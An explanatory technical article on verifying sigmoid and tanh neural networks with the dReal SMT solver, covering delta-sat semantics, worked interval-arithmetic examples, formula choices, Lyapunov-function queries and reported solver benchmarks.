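# Encoding sigmoid and tanh neural networks as dReal queries, and the network sizes reached

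## What a dReal query about a neural network asks

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in some region. Testing cannot do this. A test set holds finitely many inputs, while even a short interval of real numbers holds infinitely many, so a network may pass every test and still fail somewhere between two test points. Verification replaces the test set with a logical formula that describes the network together with the failure one fears. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution, then searches for that failure. (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories.)

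dReal is an SMT solver for formulas that go beyond linear arithmetic. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013), in *dReal*, presented it as an open-source tool for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, with polynomials, trigonometric functions and exponentials among the functions it accepts. Sigmoid and tanh neurons contain exponentials, so a user can write such a network into a dReal query as it stands, without first replacing its curves by something simpler. The price is a numerical tolerance called delta. The user chooses it, and it limits what can be concluded when the solver reports a failure.

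### The network and its property

A feedforward network computes in layers, starting with an input layer that holds the numbers entering the network. Each neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed activation function to the total. The neurons in the following layer do the same with the results. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) define the output layer as having no activation function, so it returns a plain weighted sum. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and a layer's width is its number of neurons.

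The sigmoid function, exp(x)/(exp(x) + 1), climbs from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same shape and climbs from −1 to 1. A very small tanh network is

f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x),

with one input and one hidden layer of width two. The hidden neurons have input weights 2 and 1 and no biases, and the output layer combines them with weights 1 and −1.

An input-output property is a claim that whenever the inputs lie in a certain region, the outputs meet a certain condition. In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) required a network's estimate of a car's distance from a lane marking to be within 0.25 metres of the truth for every distance and heading in a small rectangle. For the two-neuron network above, a property might be that f(x) stays below 0.5 for every x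 between −1 and 1.

These are claims about every input, and a solver of this type looks for a single solution. So the user negates the property. The query states that some input in the region breaks the condition:

there is an x in [−1, 1] with f(x) ≥ 0.5.

If the query has no solution, the property holds throughout the region. Any solution is a counterexample. When a property has several parts joined by "and", its negation joins the negated parts with "or". Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train tanh networks to be Lyapunov functions, which must be positive away from an equilibrium and must decrease along a system's motion. Their query therefore searches for a state where the network's value is zero or less, or where its rate of change is zero or more, and one such state is enough to rule out the candidate.

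The region has to be a box, which is a product of finite intervals, one for each variable. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, showed that their guarantees need both the finite intervals and the tolerance. If either is removed, the general problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Requiring finite intervals excludes little for neural networks, since their inputs usually have physical limits.

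### What the two answers establish

*δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) defines the two answers that dReal gives. Unsat means that the query has no solution. Delta-sat means that the query has a solution after its constraints are loosened by delta, so that t = 0 becomes |t| ≤ delta and t ≥ 0 becomes t ≥ −delta. In the version of the rule in *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014), a strict inequality t > 0 becomes t > −delta. Delta defaults to 0.001, according to dReal's documentation.

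Every solution of the original query also solves the loosened one. A solver that follows these definitions therefore cannot answer unsat when a real counterexample exists, so an unsat answer proves the property whatever delta the user picked. A delta-sat answer is weaker because the loosened query may have a solution when the original has none, which makes the counterexample spurious. In that case, the definitions allow the solver to return either unsat or delta-sat.

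The harm a spurious counterexample does depends on its use. Chang and colleagues add the points that dReal returns to the training data for the next round, so a spurious point is one more sample and does not affect the final proof. Someone certifying a finished network has to check whether the counterexample is real. dReal reports a delta-sat answer as a small box, with one narrow interval per variable, and evaluating the network at a point in that box often settles the question. Another option is to rerun the query with a smaller delta, though Serrano and colleagues warn that repeated reductions may never produce a definite answer.

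That warning applies mainly when the network's maximum output exactly equals the bound being checked. Suppose the property is f(x) < c on a closed box. If the maximum of f is below c, the loosened query has no solution for a small enough delta, so dReal must answer unsat. If the maximum is above c, some point violates the property by a positive margin, and a sufficiently accurate evaluation of f there confirms the violation. Shrinking delta and evaluating f more accurately both go on forever only if the maximum equals c.

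The tolerance also guarantees an answer in finite time, by a short argument in Gao and colleagues. Suppose a query has the single constraint g(x) = 0. Because the functions involved are continuous on a closed box, one can compute a grid so fine that every point of the box has a grid point nearby where g differs by less than delta/4. The procedure then evaluates g at each grid point to within delta/8. If some computed value is less than delta/2 in absolute value, then |g| is less than 5/8 of delta there, and the loosened query has a solution. Otherwise, |g| is at least 3/8 of delta at every grid point and more than 1/8 of delta everywhere else, so g never reaches zero and the answer is unsat. This procedure is impractical for a network because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, but it proves that a solver of this kind can always finish.

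An unsat answer covers the real-valued function written in the formula, not the software that runs the network, which rounds its sums. Isac and colleagues leave verifying a concrete implementation of the sigmoid to future work. To reduce the need to trust the solver's own numerical code, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014) showed in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* how to turn its unsat answers into logical proofs that a proof-checking algorithm validates.

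### Why encodings for ReLU networks do not carry over

Early work on network verification dealt almost entirely with piecewise-linear activation functions, above all the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. A query about a ReLU network needs only linear arithmetic and a choice between two cases. If b is the weighted sum that enters a neuron and v is the neuron's output, the encoding is

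(b > 0 and v = b) or (b ≤ 0 and v = 0).

Once the solver has picked a case for every neuron, the network is a linear function, and standard methods decide exactly whether a linear system has a solution. A network with n neurons has at most 2^n combinations of cases, so the number to check is finite, though it may be enormous, and no step uses a tolerance.

A tanh network cannot be reduced to a finite list of linear cases, because the graph of tanh is not straight on any interval. One can approximate the curve with line segments and carry an error term through the network, but then the query describes the approximation, and the proof must include a margin for the difference. Without this approximation, the solver has to handle the exponential function itself.

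No one knows whether any algorithm could do that exactly for every network. Isac and colleagues proved that deciding exact properties of networks built from sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and a logarithmic variant of ReLU is equivalent to a problem Tarski posed in the 1950s, which is still open. He asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and exponentiation. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh, Isac and colleagues proved only that a positive answer to Tarski's question would make exact verification decidable, because their proof of the converse uses the logarithmic variant of ReLU.

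The problem is still open. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in 1996 that the theory of the real exponential field is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement about how algebraically independent numbers and their exponentials must be, is true. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a new proof of decidability that still assumes the conjecture. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, 2026) also treats it as unproved. Some special cases are known to be decidable. For example, *Verisig* (2018) proves that exact verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights.

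This open problem doesn't prevent someone from checking a network with dReal, because asking for an answer only up to delta, over a finite box, removes the obstacle. Gao and colleagues proved that the loosened problem with exponentials and sines is NP-complete, under a technical condition on how deeply the formulas nest their functions. Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, so the practical question is how long dReal takes.

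### A two-neuron network worked by hand

dReal searches by branch and prune. It keeps a list of boxes that might contain a solution, starting with the whole region. It takes a box from the list and computes, with interval arithmetic, a range that is certain to contain every value each constraint can take there. If the range rules out a solution, the box goes. If a box survives with every side shorter than a preset width, the solver stops and answers delta-sat. It splits any other surviving box in two and puts both halves on the list. An empty list means unsat.

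Take f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) on [−1, 1] again, with the property f(x) < 0.5. Calculus gives the true maximum, about 0.3003 near x = 0.531, so the property holds with room to spare. The solver does not have that information and must work from bounds. Since tanh always rises, on a box from lo to hi the term tanh(2x) is at most tanh(2·hi) and the term tanh(x) is at least tanh(lo). Hence

f(x) ≤ tanh(2·hi) − tanh(lo).

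On the full box this bound is 0.9640 + 0.7616 = 1.7256, nearly six times the true maximum. It is this loose because it uses x = 1 in the first neuron and x = −1 in the second, although both neurons receive the same x. In a narrower box these two values are closer together, so the bound is tighter. The rule is to halve every box whose bound is 0.5 or more.

The first split gives [−1, 0] with bound 0.7616 and [0, 1] with bound 0.9640, so both need halving. On the left this already suffices. On the right, [0, 0.5] has bound 0.7616, and [0.5, 1] misses by a hair at 0.5019. Halving [0, 0.5] leaves one more failure, [0.25, 0.5] at 0.5167. After six splits, seven boxes remain and every one passes:

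| Box | tanh(2·hi) | tanh(lo) | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −0.5] | −0.7616 | −0.7616 | 0.0000 |
| [−0.5, 0] | 0.0000 | −0.4621 | 0.4621 |
| [0, 0.25] | 0.4621 | 0.0000 | 0.4621 |
| [0.25, 0.375] | 0.6351 | 0.2449 | 0.3902 |
| [0.375, 0.5] | 0.7616 | 0.3584 | 0.4032 |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.9051 | 0.4621 | 0.4430 |
| [0.75, 1] | 0.9640 | 0.6351 | 0.3289 |

The seven boxes cover [−1, 1] and none can contain a point with f(x) ≥ 0.5, so the query is unsat. The table is a complete proof, though a solver would also round each bound upwards to be safe.

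dReal also shrinks boxes before it splits them, which is the pruning half of the name. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with the constraint x − y² = 0, where x lies in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. For y between 2 and 4 the left side is always negative, so the solver can cut y down to [0, 2] in one step and lose no solution.

Pruning alone settles the two-neuron query, without any splits. A counterexample needs tanh(2x) ≥ 0.5 + tanh(x). Since tanh(x) is at least −0.7616 on the starting box, tanh(2x) must be at least −0.2616, which forces x ≥ −0.134. Similarly, tanh(2x) is at most 0.9640, so tanh(x) can be at most 0.4640, which forces x ≤ 0.502. Repeating the calculation on the smaller box [−0.134, 0.502] gives [0.192, 0.270]. A third round gives x ≥ 0.424, which contradicts x ≤ 0.270, so the box is empty. Pruning is easy here because there is only one input. With many inputs, a bound on one of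 them has to allow for every value the others might take, so each round removes less.

The work also depends on how close the property is to failing. If the threshold is lowered from 0.5 to 0.31, the query becomes f(x) ≥ 0.31. The property is still true, but the gap between the threshold and the maximum shrinks from about 0.2 to 0.0097. Near the peak, the bound overshoots the true value by roughly 0.76 times the width of the box, so boxes there must be narrower than about 0.013. Repeatedly halving an interval of length 2 first gets below that at a width of 1/128, whereas the earlier proof needed no box narrower than 1/8. Splitting alone now takes 37 boxes instead of seven, most of them near the peak, and pruning alone takes thirteen rounds instead of three.

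If the boxes must be 16 times narrower, dReal needs up to 16 times as many of them with one input, which is a modest amount of extra work, but up to 16^10 (about a trillion) times as many with ten inputs.

With the threshold closer still, at 0.301, the property remains true, but delta can change dReal's answer. At the default tolerance of 0.001, the loosened query is f(x) ≥ 0.300, which x = 0.531 satisfies. dReal may then answer delta-sat and return a box around a point that does not violate the property. It is guaranteed to answer unsat only if delta is below about 0.0007.

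## Writing sigmoid, tanh and their derivatives as formulas

The first bound on the two-neuron network was loose because x occurs in both neurons. The same thing can happen inside a single neuron, because tanh has several equivalent textbook formulas and one of them contains x four times. If the person writing the query chooses a poor formula, dReal gets looser bounds and has more boxes to split.

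### Equal formulas, unequal bounds

On [0, 1], tanh climbs from 0 to 0.762. Its usual definition is

tanh(x) = (e^x − e^−x)/(e^x + e^−x).

Interval arithmetic evaluates (e^x − e^−x)/(e^x + e^−x) from the inside out. For x in [0, 1], e^x lies in [1, 2.718] and e^−x in [0.368, 1], so the numerator lies in [0, 2.350] and the denominator in [1.368, 3.718]. Dividing the largest numerator by the smallest denominator gives an upper bound of 1.718, although tanh never reaches 1. No single x produces that quotient, because the numerator is largest at x = 1 and the denominator is smallest at x = 0.

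Multiplying top and bottom by e^x and simplifying gives

tanh(x) = 1 − 2/(e^(2x) + 1).

Here x occurs once. The denominator lies in [2, 8.389], and the result is the true range, [0, 0.762]. In general, interval arithmetic returns the exact range, apart from rounding, if every variable occurs only once in an expression made of continuous operations. When a variable occurs more than once, the computed range still contains the true range but may be wider.

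The excess grows quickly with the width of the interval. On [−r, r], the first formula has an upper bound of (e^(2r) − 1)/2, which is 26.8 for r = 2 and about 11,000 for r = 5. The solver then has to allow for inputs of that size in the next layer. The four-exponential formula is used in benchmarks for solvers that have no built-in tanh.

The table compares formulas for sigmoid, tanh and their derivatives. In the derivative rows, s is sigmoid(x) and t is tanh(x), both already bounded exactly.

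| Function on [0, 1] | Formula | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | (e^x − e^−x)/(e^x + e^−x) | [0, 1.718] | [0, 0.762] |
| tanh | 1 − 2/(e^(2x) + 1) | [0, 0.762] | [0, 0.762] |
| sigmoid | e^x/(e^x + 1) | [0.269, 1.359] | [0.5, 0.731] |
| sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^−x) | [0.5, 0.731] | [0.5, 0.731] |
| derivative of sigmoid | s(1 − s) | [0.134, 0.366] | [0.197, 0.25] |
| derivative of sigmoid | 1/4 − (s − 1/2)² | [0.197, 0.25] | [0.197, 0.25] |
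| derivative of tanh | (1 − t)(1 + t) | [0.238, 1.762] | [0.420, 1] |
| derivative of tanh | 1 − t² | [0.420, 1] | [0.420, 1] |

The solver has to treat (s − 1/2)² in 1/4 − (s − 1/2)² as a square. If it treats the term as a product of two unrelated factors, then on an interval where s − 1/2 changes sign it will multiply negative values by positive ones, and the range it computes for the square will include negative numbers. dReal's documentation describes its products as multiplications of powers, so it probably merges equal factors itself, but writing the power explicitly avoids relying on this.

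Pruning partly compensates for a poorly written formula. dReal prunes with a routine from the interval library Ibex that makes two passes over a constraint. The forward pass starts from the variables and computes a range for every subexpression. The backward pass starts from the range the constraint allows and narrows the range of each subexpression, and finally those of the variables. According to Ibex's documentation, this narrowing becomes less accurate as variables occur more often in the constraint.

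Suppose the constraint is tanh(x) ≥ 0.9 on [0, 1], which has no solution. With either exact formula, the forward pass computes an upper bound of 0.762 for tanh(x) and discards the box. With the four-exponential formula, the upper bound is 1.718, so the forward pass cannot discard the box, and the backward pass narrows x to [0.469, 0.808]. The second forward pass computes an upper bound of 0.879 on this smaller box and discards it.

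One extra round takes little compute. But the example places a constraint of 0.9 directly on the neuron, which a network query rarely does. A query usually constrains the output, which is a weighted sum of many neurons. If the other neurons can vary widely, almost any value of this one satisfies the query, so the backward pass barely tightens the loose forward bounds.

### What dReal accepts

dReal's documentation lists exp, log, square roots, powers, absolute values, min and max, the trigonometric functions and their inverses, and sinh, cosh and tanh, but not sigmoid. A tanh neuron can therefore be encoded directly, while a sigmoid neuron needs a formula such as 1/(1 + exp(−x)) or (1 + tanh(x/2))/2, both of which contain x once.

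In the text format that SMT solvers share, SMT-LIB, operators come before their arguments. Debian's *dreal.drv*, a file that tells the program-verification tool Why3 how to write dReal input, translates the hyperbolic tangent as (tanh x) and a square as (pow x 2). The query about the two-neuron network takes six lines:

```
(set-logic QF_NRA)
(declare-fun x () Real)
(assert (<= (- 1) x))
(assert (<= x 1))
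(assert (>= (- (tanh (* 2 x)) (tanh x)) 0.5))
(check-sat)
```

The choice of formula also affects when dReal stops with a delta-sat answer. According to its documentation, the current version, dReal 4, returns delta-sat once each constraint either holds throughout the box or evaluates to an interval no wider than delta. A looser formula evaluates to a wider interval on the same box, so the solver has to split further before it can return even a counterexample.

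### The Lie derivative when the network is the Lyapunov function

A query about a Lyapunov function V needs only the network's output to check the sign of V(x), but to check that V decreases it needs the Lie derivative, the rate at which V changes along the system's motion. If the state x moves according to dx/dt = f(x), where f is now the system's law of motion, this rate is the sum of (∂V/∂x_i) f_i(x) over all state variables.

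For a network with one hidden layer,

V(x) = Σ_j a_j tanh(w_j·x + b_j) + c,

where w_j holds the input weights of neuron j, b_j is its bias and a_j is its output weight. The derivative of tanh(z) is 1 − tanh²(z), so the chain rule gives

∂V/∂x_i = Σ_j a_j (1 − tanh²(w_j·x + b_j)) w_ji.

Multiplying by f_i(x), adding over i and collecting the terms of each neuron gives the Lie derivative:

Σ_j a_j (1 − tanh²(w_j·x + b_j)) (w_j·f(x)).

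ReLU networks have no derivative at their kinks, which is why Chang and colleagues use tanh.

Collecting terms by neuron is worth the trouble. Chang and colleagues illustrate their query with a single neuron, V = tanh(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b), and a system in which x₁ changes at the rate −x₂² and x₂ at the rate sin(x₁). They write one term per state variable, so the factor 1 − tanh² appears twice. Set a₁ = a₂ = 1 and b = 0, and take the box with x₁ in [0.1, 0.2] and x₂ in [0.6, 1]. The factor lies in [0.305, 0.635]. Bounding the two terms separately and adding them gives [−0.604, 0.016], which leaves the sign open, and the box needs splitting. With the factor taken out, the expression is

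(1 − tanh²(x₁ + x₂)) (sin(x₁) − x₂²),

and its bound is [−0.571, −0.049]. V decreases everywhere in the box, and the solver can discard it for this part of the query.

In this one-neuron case, the tanh term can be dropped from the derivative condition. The factor 1 − tanh² is always positive, so the sign of the derivative depends only on sin(x₁) − x₂². This simplification no longer works when several neurons with different factors are added together. A useful Lyapunov function needs several neurons, because a single tanh neuron that is zero at the equilibrium is negative on one side of it.

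With two hidden layers, let h₁ = tanh(W₁x + b₁) and h₂ = tanh(W₂h₁ + b₂), with tanh applied to each entry, and let V = a·h₂ + c. Write D₁ and D₂ for the diagonal matrices whose entries are 1 − h² for the neurons of each layer. The Lie derivative is then the product

aᵀ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ f(x).

If the second layer is a single neuron, D₂ is one positive number, and the user can drop it without changing the sign.

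This expression is much larger than V. Suppose both layers have ten neurons and the query writes out the whole expression without sharing subexpressions. V has 10 tanh terms from the second layer, each containing 10 from the first, for a total of 110. The Lie derivative has 210 tanh terms when multiplied out with the second layer on the outside, and 1,110 with the first layer on the outside, because each second-layer factor then appears ten times. Declaring neurons as variables avoids these copies but gives the solver more dimensions to search.

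The Lie derivative is harder to bound than V, as well as larger. V is a weighted sum of tanh terms, and because tanh is increasing, the bounds on each term come from the endpoints of its input interval. The Lie derivative multiplies quantities that all depend on the same x, and w_j·f(x) can change sign, so a loose bound on one factor widens the bounds on the product in both directions. The factor f also brings in all the nonlinearity of the physical system, including the controller network if there is one.

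Delta also causes a problem at an equilibrium, where f(x) = 0. The Lie derivative is exactly zero there, so the condition "V fails to decrease" holds for every candidate. Chang and colleagues therefore require the sum of the squared state variables to be at least a small constant, which excludes a ball around the equilibrium.

Further out, saturated neurons have a similar effect. At z = 4, the factor 1 − tanh²(z) is only 0.00134. If a neuron there has a_j = 1 and w_j·f(x) = −0.5, and the other neurons contribute nothing, the Lie derivative is about −0.0007. V is decreasing, but with the default delta of 0.001, any rate of −0.001 or more satisfies the loosened query, so dReal may return a spurious counterexample. Multiplying the constraint by 100, or making delta 100 times smaller, removes this counterexample.

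### Weights, inputs and layers

A trained weight is usually a 32-bit floating-point number, which has an exact decimal expansion. For example, the 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is exactly 0.100000001490116119384765625. Passing a weight to dReal through Python or C++ loses no precision, because dReal stores constants as 64-bit numbers, which include all the 32-bit ones. According to its documentation, dReal converts a decimal given as text by rounding it once down and once up, so that the resulting interval contains the written number.

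dReal cannot correct for weights that were rounded before they were written into the formula. Rounding to four decimal places changes each weight by up to 0.00005. In a neuron with 100 inputs between −1 and 1, the weighted sum can then be off by 0.005, which is five times the default delta. An unsat answer therefore holds for the network with rounded weights, which differs slightly from the original.

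Most networks also expect scaled inputs. The scaling, usually (x − m)/k for constants m and k, can go into the formula or into the limits of the box. Putting it in the limits is usually better for dReal, because its documented branching rule splits the widest interval among the variables that still matter. Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, trained networks on the speed of a train, up to 83.4 metres per second, and on two positions along a 50,000-metre track. In those units, a solver with dReal's rule would halve each position ten times before it first split the speed. If all three inputs ran from 0 to 1, it would treat them alike.

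It is easy to confuse scaled and unscaled units. For images with pixel values from 0 to 255, Grundt and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 2.55, which is 0.01 after scaling. Applying 2.55 to the scaled pixels would make the query cover every possible image.

For a classifier, the property to verify is usually that the correct class has the largest output. Its negation is that at least one wrong class has an output at least as large as the correct class's. One can give dReal this condition as a disjunction with one case per wrong class, or as a single constraint using the built-in max. Grundt and colleagues instead made a separate query for each wrong class, which meant nine per image for handwritten digits. The property holds if dReal returns unsat for all nine. Separate queries can run in parallel, and a hard one does not delay the others, but the solver repeats any work they share.

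A query that compares two outputs should subtract their weights before it is passed to the solver. Suppose a hidden neuron with output h in [0, 1] has weight 2.0 towards one class and 1.9 towards another. Bounding the two outputs separately puts this neuron's contribution to their difference in [−1.9, 2], while writing the contribution as 0.1h narrows the range to [0, 0.1]. The query can also leave out a final softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities, because softmax preserves their order. Sigmoid preserves order too, so "sigmoid(z) is at least 0.5" can become "z is at least 0".

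dReal has no operation for convolutional layers, so they need to be unrolled. Each output of a convolution is a weighted sum over a small patch of the image, and all patches share the same weights. A 3 × 3 filter on a 28 × 28 image without padding has 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so it becomes 676 sums of nine products and a bias. Average pooling over four values is another weighted sum. Max pooling becomes nested calls such as max(max(a, b), max(c, d)), which work in a query about outputs but have no derivative where two values tie. Serrano and colleagues used a tensor library for this kind of translation.

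### The network that actually runs

A user can account for the difference between the formula and the deployed network's rounded arithmetic by bounding the rounding error by hand and tightening the property by that amount. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sum of n products differs from the exact value by at most about n × 2^−24 times the sum of the terms' absolute values. For 100 products whose absolute values add up to 20, that is 0.00012. Tanh's slope never exceeds 1, so it does not enlarge the error. If the absolute values of the output layer's weights add up to 10, the output can be off by about 0.0012, plus smaller errors from the last sum and the software's tanh routine. To prove that the deployed output stays below 0.5, the user would ask dReal for a point where the formula reaches 0.498. The worst-case margin grows with more layers and can become too large to be useful.

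*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) starts from the network's code instead. Its tool, ESBMC, executes the code symbolically and translates the result into a logical formula, so the query accounts for finite precision. This suits ReLU networks because ReLU is a simple if-then-else in code, whereas a tanh routine is longer and its details vary between libraries.

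The gap between the real-valued formula and the floating-point network matters less for Lyapunov functions. The network V serves only to prove stability and is never deployed, so the real-valued formula is the right one to check. Rounding still matters in the controller if it is also a network.

### Three sigmoid encodings compared in iSAT

Grundt and colleagues measured how much the encoding of the sigmoid affects run time. They tested three encodings in iSAT, an SMT solver that, like dReal, alternates between shrinking intervals and splitting them.

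The compositional encoding builds the function from operations iSAT already had. iSAT has no division, so z = 1/(1 + e^−x) becomes 1 = z(1 + exp(−x)). The dedicated encoding adds a new rule to the solver. The rule bounds the output using the ends of the input interval and bounds the input using the inverse function, rounding outwards both times. The approximating encoding covers the curve with rectangles, each 0.5 wide between −8 and 8, with one more at each end.

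The first test used 16 networks that advise a train to brake if it could not otherwise stop 400 metres short of the train ahead. Each network had three inputs, two outputs and two to five hidden layers of 12, 25, 50 or 100 neurons, for a total of 24 to 500 hidden neurons. Each encoding had 64 runs, one for each of the four input regions per network, with a limit of four hours per run.

| Encoding | Runs finished, of 64 | Total time, with timeouts counted as 4 hours |
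|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 36 | 4.87 days |
| Compositional | 32 | 5.74 days |
| Approximating | 26 | 7.14 days |

Timeouts make up most of these totals. The finished runs took about five hours with the dedicated encoding (36 runs), about ten hours with the compositional one (32 runs), and about nineteen hours with the approximating one (26 runs).

The rectangles performed worst even though they avoid the exponential function. Grundt and colleagues suspect the cause is the added logic, which comes to 34 if-then conditions per neuron, or 17,000 for the largest network. The rectangles are also imprecise, and splitting the input interval doesn't fix this. For any input between 0 and 0.5, the output may be anything from 0.5 to 0.622, however narrow the interval becomes. In one of the four regions, the solver proved the property for two networks with the other two encodings, but for none with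 the rectangles.

The gap between the other two encodings is smaller, which the rule about repeated variables may explain. The compositional formula contains x once, so its bounds are as tight as those of the dedicated rule but take more steps to compute. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the extra steps. It did not include a formula with loose bounds, such as the four-exponential tanh, which could have a much larger effect.

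For the second round, Grundt and colleagues first fixed iSAT's preprocessing, which had taken exponentially longer as the number of terms in a sum grew because iSAT stored long sums as lopsided trees. Using balanced trees sped up both preprocessing and solving. They then tried to prove that each brake network always advises braking when the trains are less than 400 metres apart and the speed is between 20 and 80 metres per second. With the dedicated encoding, iSAT finished 8 of the 16 queries and proved six networks safe. The two largest had 200 neurons each, one in two layers of 100 and the other in four layers of 50. With the compositional encoding, iSAT finished four queries and proved two networks safe, the larger with 60 neurons.

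With the dedicated encoding, the proof succeeded for the network with four layers of 50 neurons but not for the one with four layers of 12, so size alone does not explain the results.

On handwritten digits, the dedicated encoding lost its advantage over the compositional one. Each encoding was tested on 360 queries, covering two networks, 20 images and nine wrong classes per image. The networks had 784 inputs and 588 or 1,176 hidden neurons. The dedicated encoding proved 119 queries and the compositional one 118, split almost evenly between the two networks, and the remaining queries timed out. An image counts as safe only when all nine of its queries succeed, so at most 13 of the 40 image-network pairs can have been fully proved.

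Queries were feasible for a network with 1,176 neurons but not for many brake networks with fewer than 100, probably because of the input regions. Changing each pixel by at most 0.01 changes the neurons' values very little, so the first bounds may already be tight enough for a proof. If they are not, splitting the ranges of 784 inputs is impractical. The brake queries have only three inputs, but these cover much of the track and most of the possible speeds.

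Grundt and colleagues did not test dReal, so these run times do not carry over to it. They advise building a dedicated rule only for functions that occur often. dReal already has one for tanh, and for sigmoid the compositional formula looks like a reasonable substitute. The formula may even need less computation in dReal than in iSAT, because dReal passes the whole constraint to Ibex and adds no variables to its search. iSAT creates auxiliary variables for the formula's intermediate steps and can split on them, and Grundt and colleagues could not establish whether those extra splits help or hurt.

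## Keeping a variable for each neuron or substituting it away

dReal adds no variables of its own, so it can split on a neuron's value only if the query declares a variable for that neuron. A neuron-variable encoding declares one for every neuron, with an equation relating it to the previous layer. A substituted encoding writes the whole network as one expression in its inputs. An unsat answer proves the property in either encoding, but the work the solver does and the meaning of a delta-sat answer can differ greatly.

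### One query in two encodings

dReal's Python interface makes the difference easy to see. This is the query about the two-neuron network, f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), in both encodings:

```
from dreal import *
x, h1, h2 = Variable("x"), Variable("h1"), Variable("h2")

substituted = And(-1 <= x, x <= 1,
                  tanh(2*x) - tanh(x) >= 0.5)

with_neurons = And(-1 <= x, x <= 1,
                   -1 <= h1, h1 <= 1,
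                   -1 <= h2, h2 <= 1,
                   h1 == tanh(2*x),
                   h2 == tanh(x),
                   h1 - h2 >= 0.5)

CheckSatisfiability(substituted, 0.001)
CheckSatisfiability(with_neurons, 0.001)
```

Neuron variables need finite intervals like any other variable, and [−1, 1] is always safe for tanh. In Python, the constraint that defines a neuron variable needs a double equals sign. With a single sign, `h1 = tanh(2*x)` only names the expression, and any formula that uses the name is still a substituted encoding.

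### Which variables the solver splits

*LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python tool that trains neural networks as Lyapunov functions and checks them with dReal. Its examples use two hidden layers of 30 neurons. For a tanh network of this size with two inputs, keeping a variable for each neuron gives a query with 62 variables, while substituting the neurons away leaves only the two inputs.

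The worst-case running time of branch and prune grows exponentially with the number of variables, but the two inputs determine the values of all 60 neuron variables. Once the inputs lie in a narrow box, the equations confine every neuron to a narrow interval too, so a solver that split only the inputs would search only two dimensions in both encodings.

dReal does not restrict itself in this way. Branch and prune, as Gao and colleagues formalise it, gives inputs no special place among the variables. The widest-first rule in dReal's documentation applies to every variable in a constraint that has yet to pass the stopping test. An equation between a neuron and its formula almost never holds throughout a box, so a neuron stays a candidate until its equation is narrow, even if its weight in the next layer is close to zero.

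When dReal starts splitting the neurons' intervals depends on the units of the inputs. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) checked a network that steers a car along a path. Its inputs are a distance error between −5 and 5 and an angle error between about −π/2 and π/2. If each neuron had its own variable, dReal would first halve the distance interval three times and the angle interval once, leaving them 1.25 and about 1.57 wide. It would then halve any neuron's interval that was still close to 2 wide.

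Splitting the range of a neuron can help. If h = tanh(w·x + b), halving the range of h cuts the input region along a slanted plane where w·x + b is constant. Splitting the inputs can only approximate that cut with many small boxes. Narrowing the range of a first-layer neuron also tightens the bounds on every neuron it feeds.

Splitting on neuron variables wastes work when a layer has many more neurons than the network has inputs. If the solver splits each of the 30 first-layer neurons once, it creates 2^30 combinations of halves, about a billion. Each split corresponds to a line in the plane of the two inputs, and 30 lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 30 + 435 = 466 regions, so nearly all the combinations are empty. Pruning removes many of them early, but dReal's standard pruning routine works on one constraint at a time, and the contradiction often appears only when several neurons' equations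 are combined.

The choice of which variable to split matters in any query. *Evaluating Branching Heuristics in Interval Constraint Propagation for Satisfiability* (2019) gives an example with two variables in which splitting the right one ends the search in one step. Zufferey (2016) listed two alternative splitting rules among dReal's options, but dReal 4's command-line options include neither. A user can still influence the widest-first rule by rescaling an input to a wider interval, which makes the solver halve that input more often before splitting a neuron's variable.

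Run time also depends on the range of the variables, not only on their number. Liu and colleagues report that a ten-variable query about a quadratic Lyapunov function took 0.19 seconds when every variable ranged from −1 to 1, but returned no answer within twelve hours when every variable ranged from −10 to 10.

### How large the formula gets

Substituting the neuron variables away duplicates terms. In the network with two hidden layers of 30, each second-layer neuron takes all 30 first-layer neurons as inputs. Written out in full, the output contains 30 second-layer tanh terms and 30 × 30 = 900 first-layer ones, 930 in total, and each network input occurs 900 times. If repeated terms can be shared instead of written out again, 60 tanh terms are enough. The encoding with a variable for each neuron also has 60, one per equation.

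The number of multiplications grows less, from 990 with sharing to 2,730 without, because the 900 weights between the hidden layers occur once either way. With a third hidden layer of 30 neurons, the written-out formula has 30 + 900 + 27,000 = 27,930 tanh terms, compared with 90 with sharing.

Lyapunov queries need several such expressions at once. To show that W decreases between two of its level sets, Liu and colleagues check that its Lie derivative is at most −ε wherever c₁ ≤ W(x) ≤ c₂. The negated query requires W(x) ≥ c₁, W(x) ≤ c₂ and a Lie derivative greater than −ε. Each condition on W has 930 tanh terms when written out, and the Lie derivative has 1,830 if the second layer stays on the outside. The query then has 3,690 tanh terms for the same 60 neurons.

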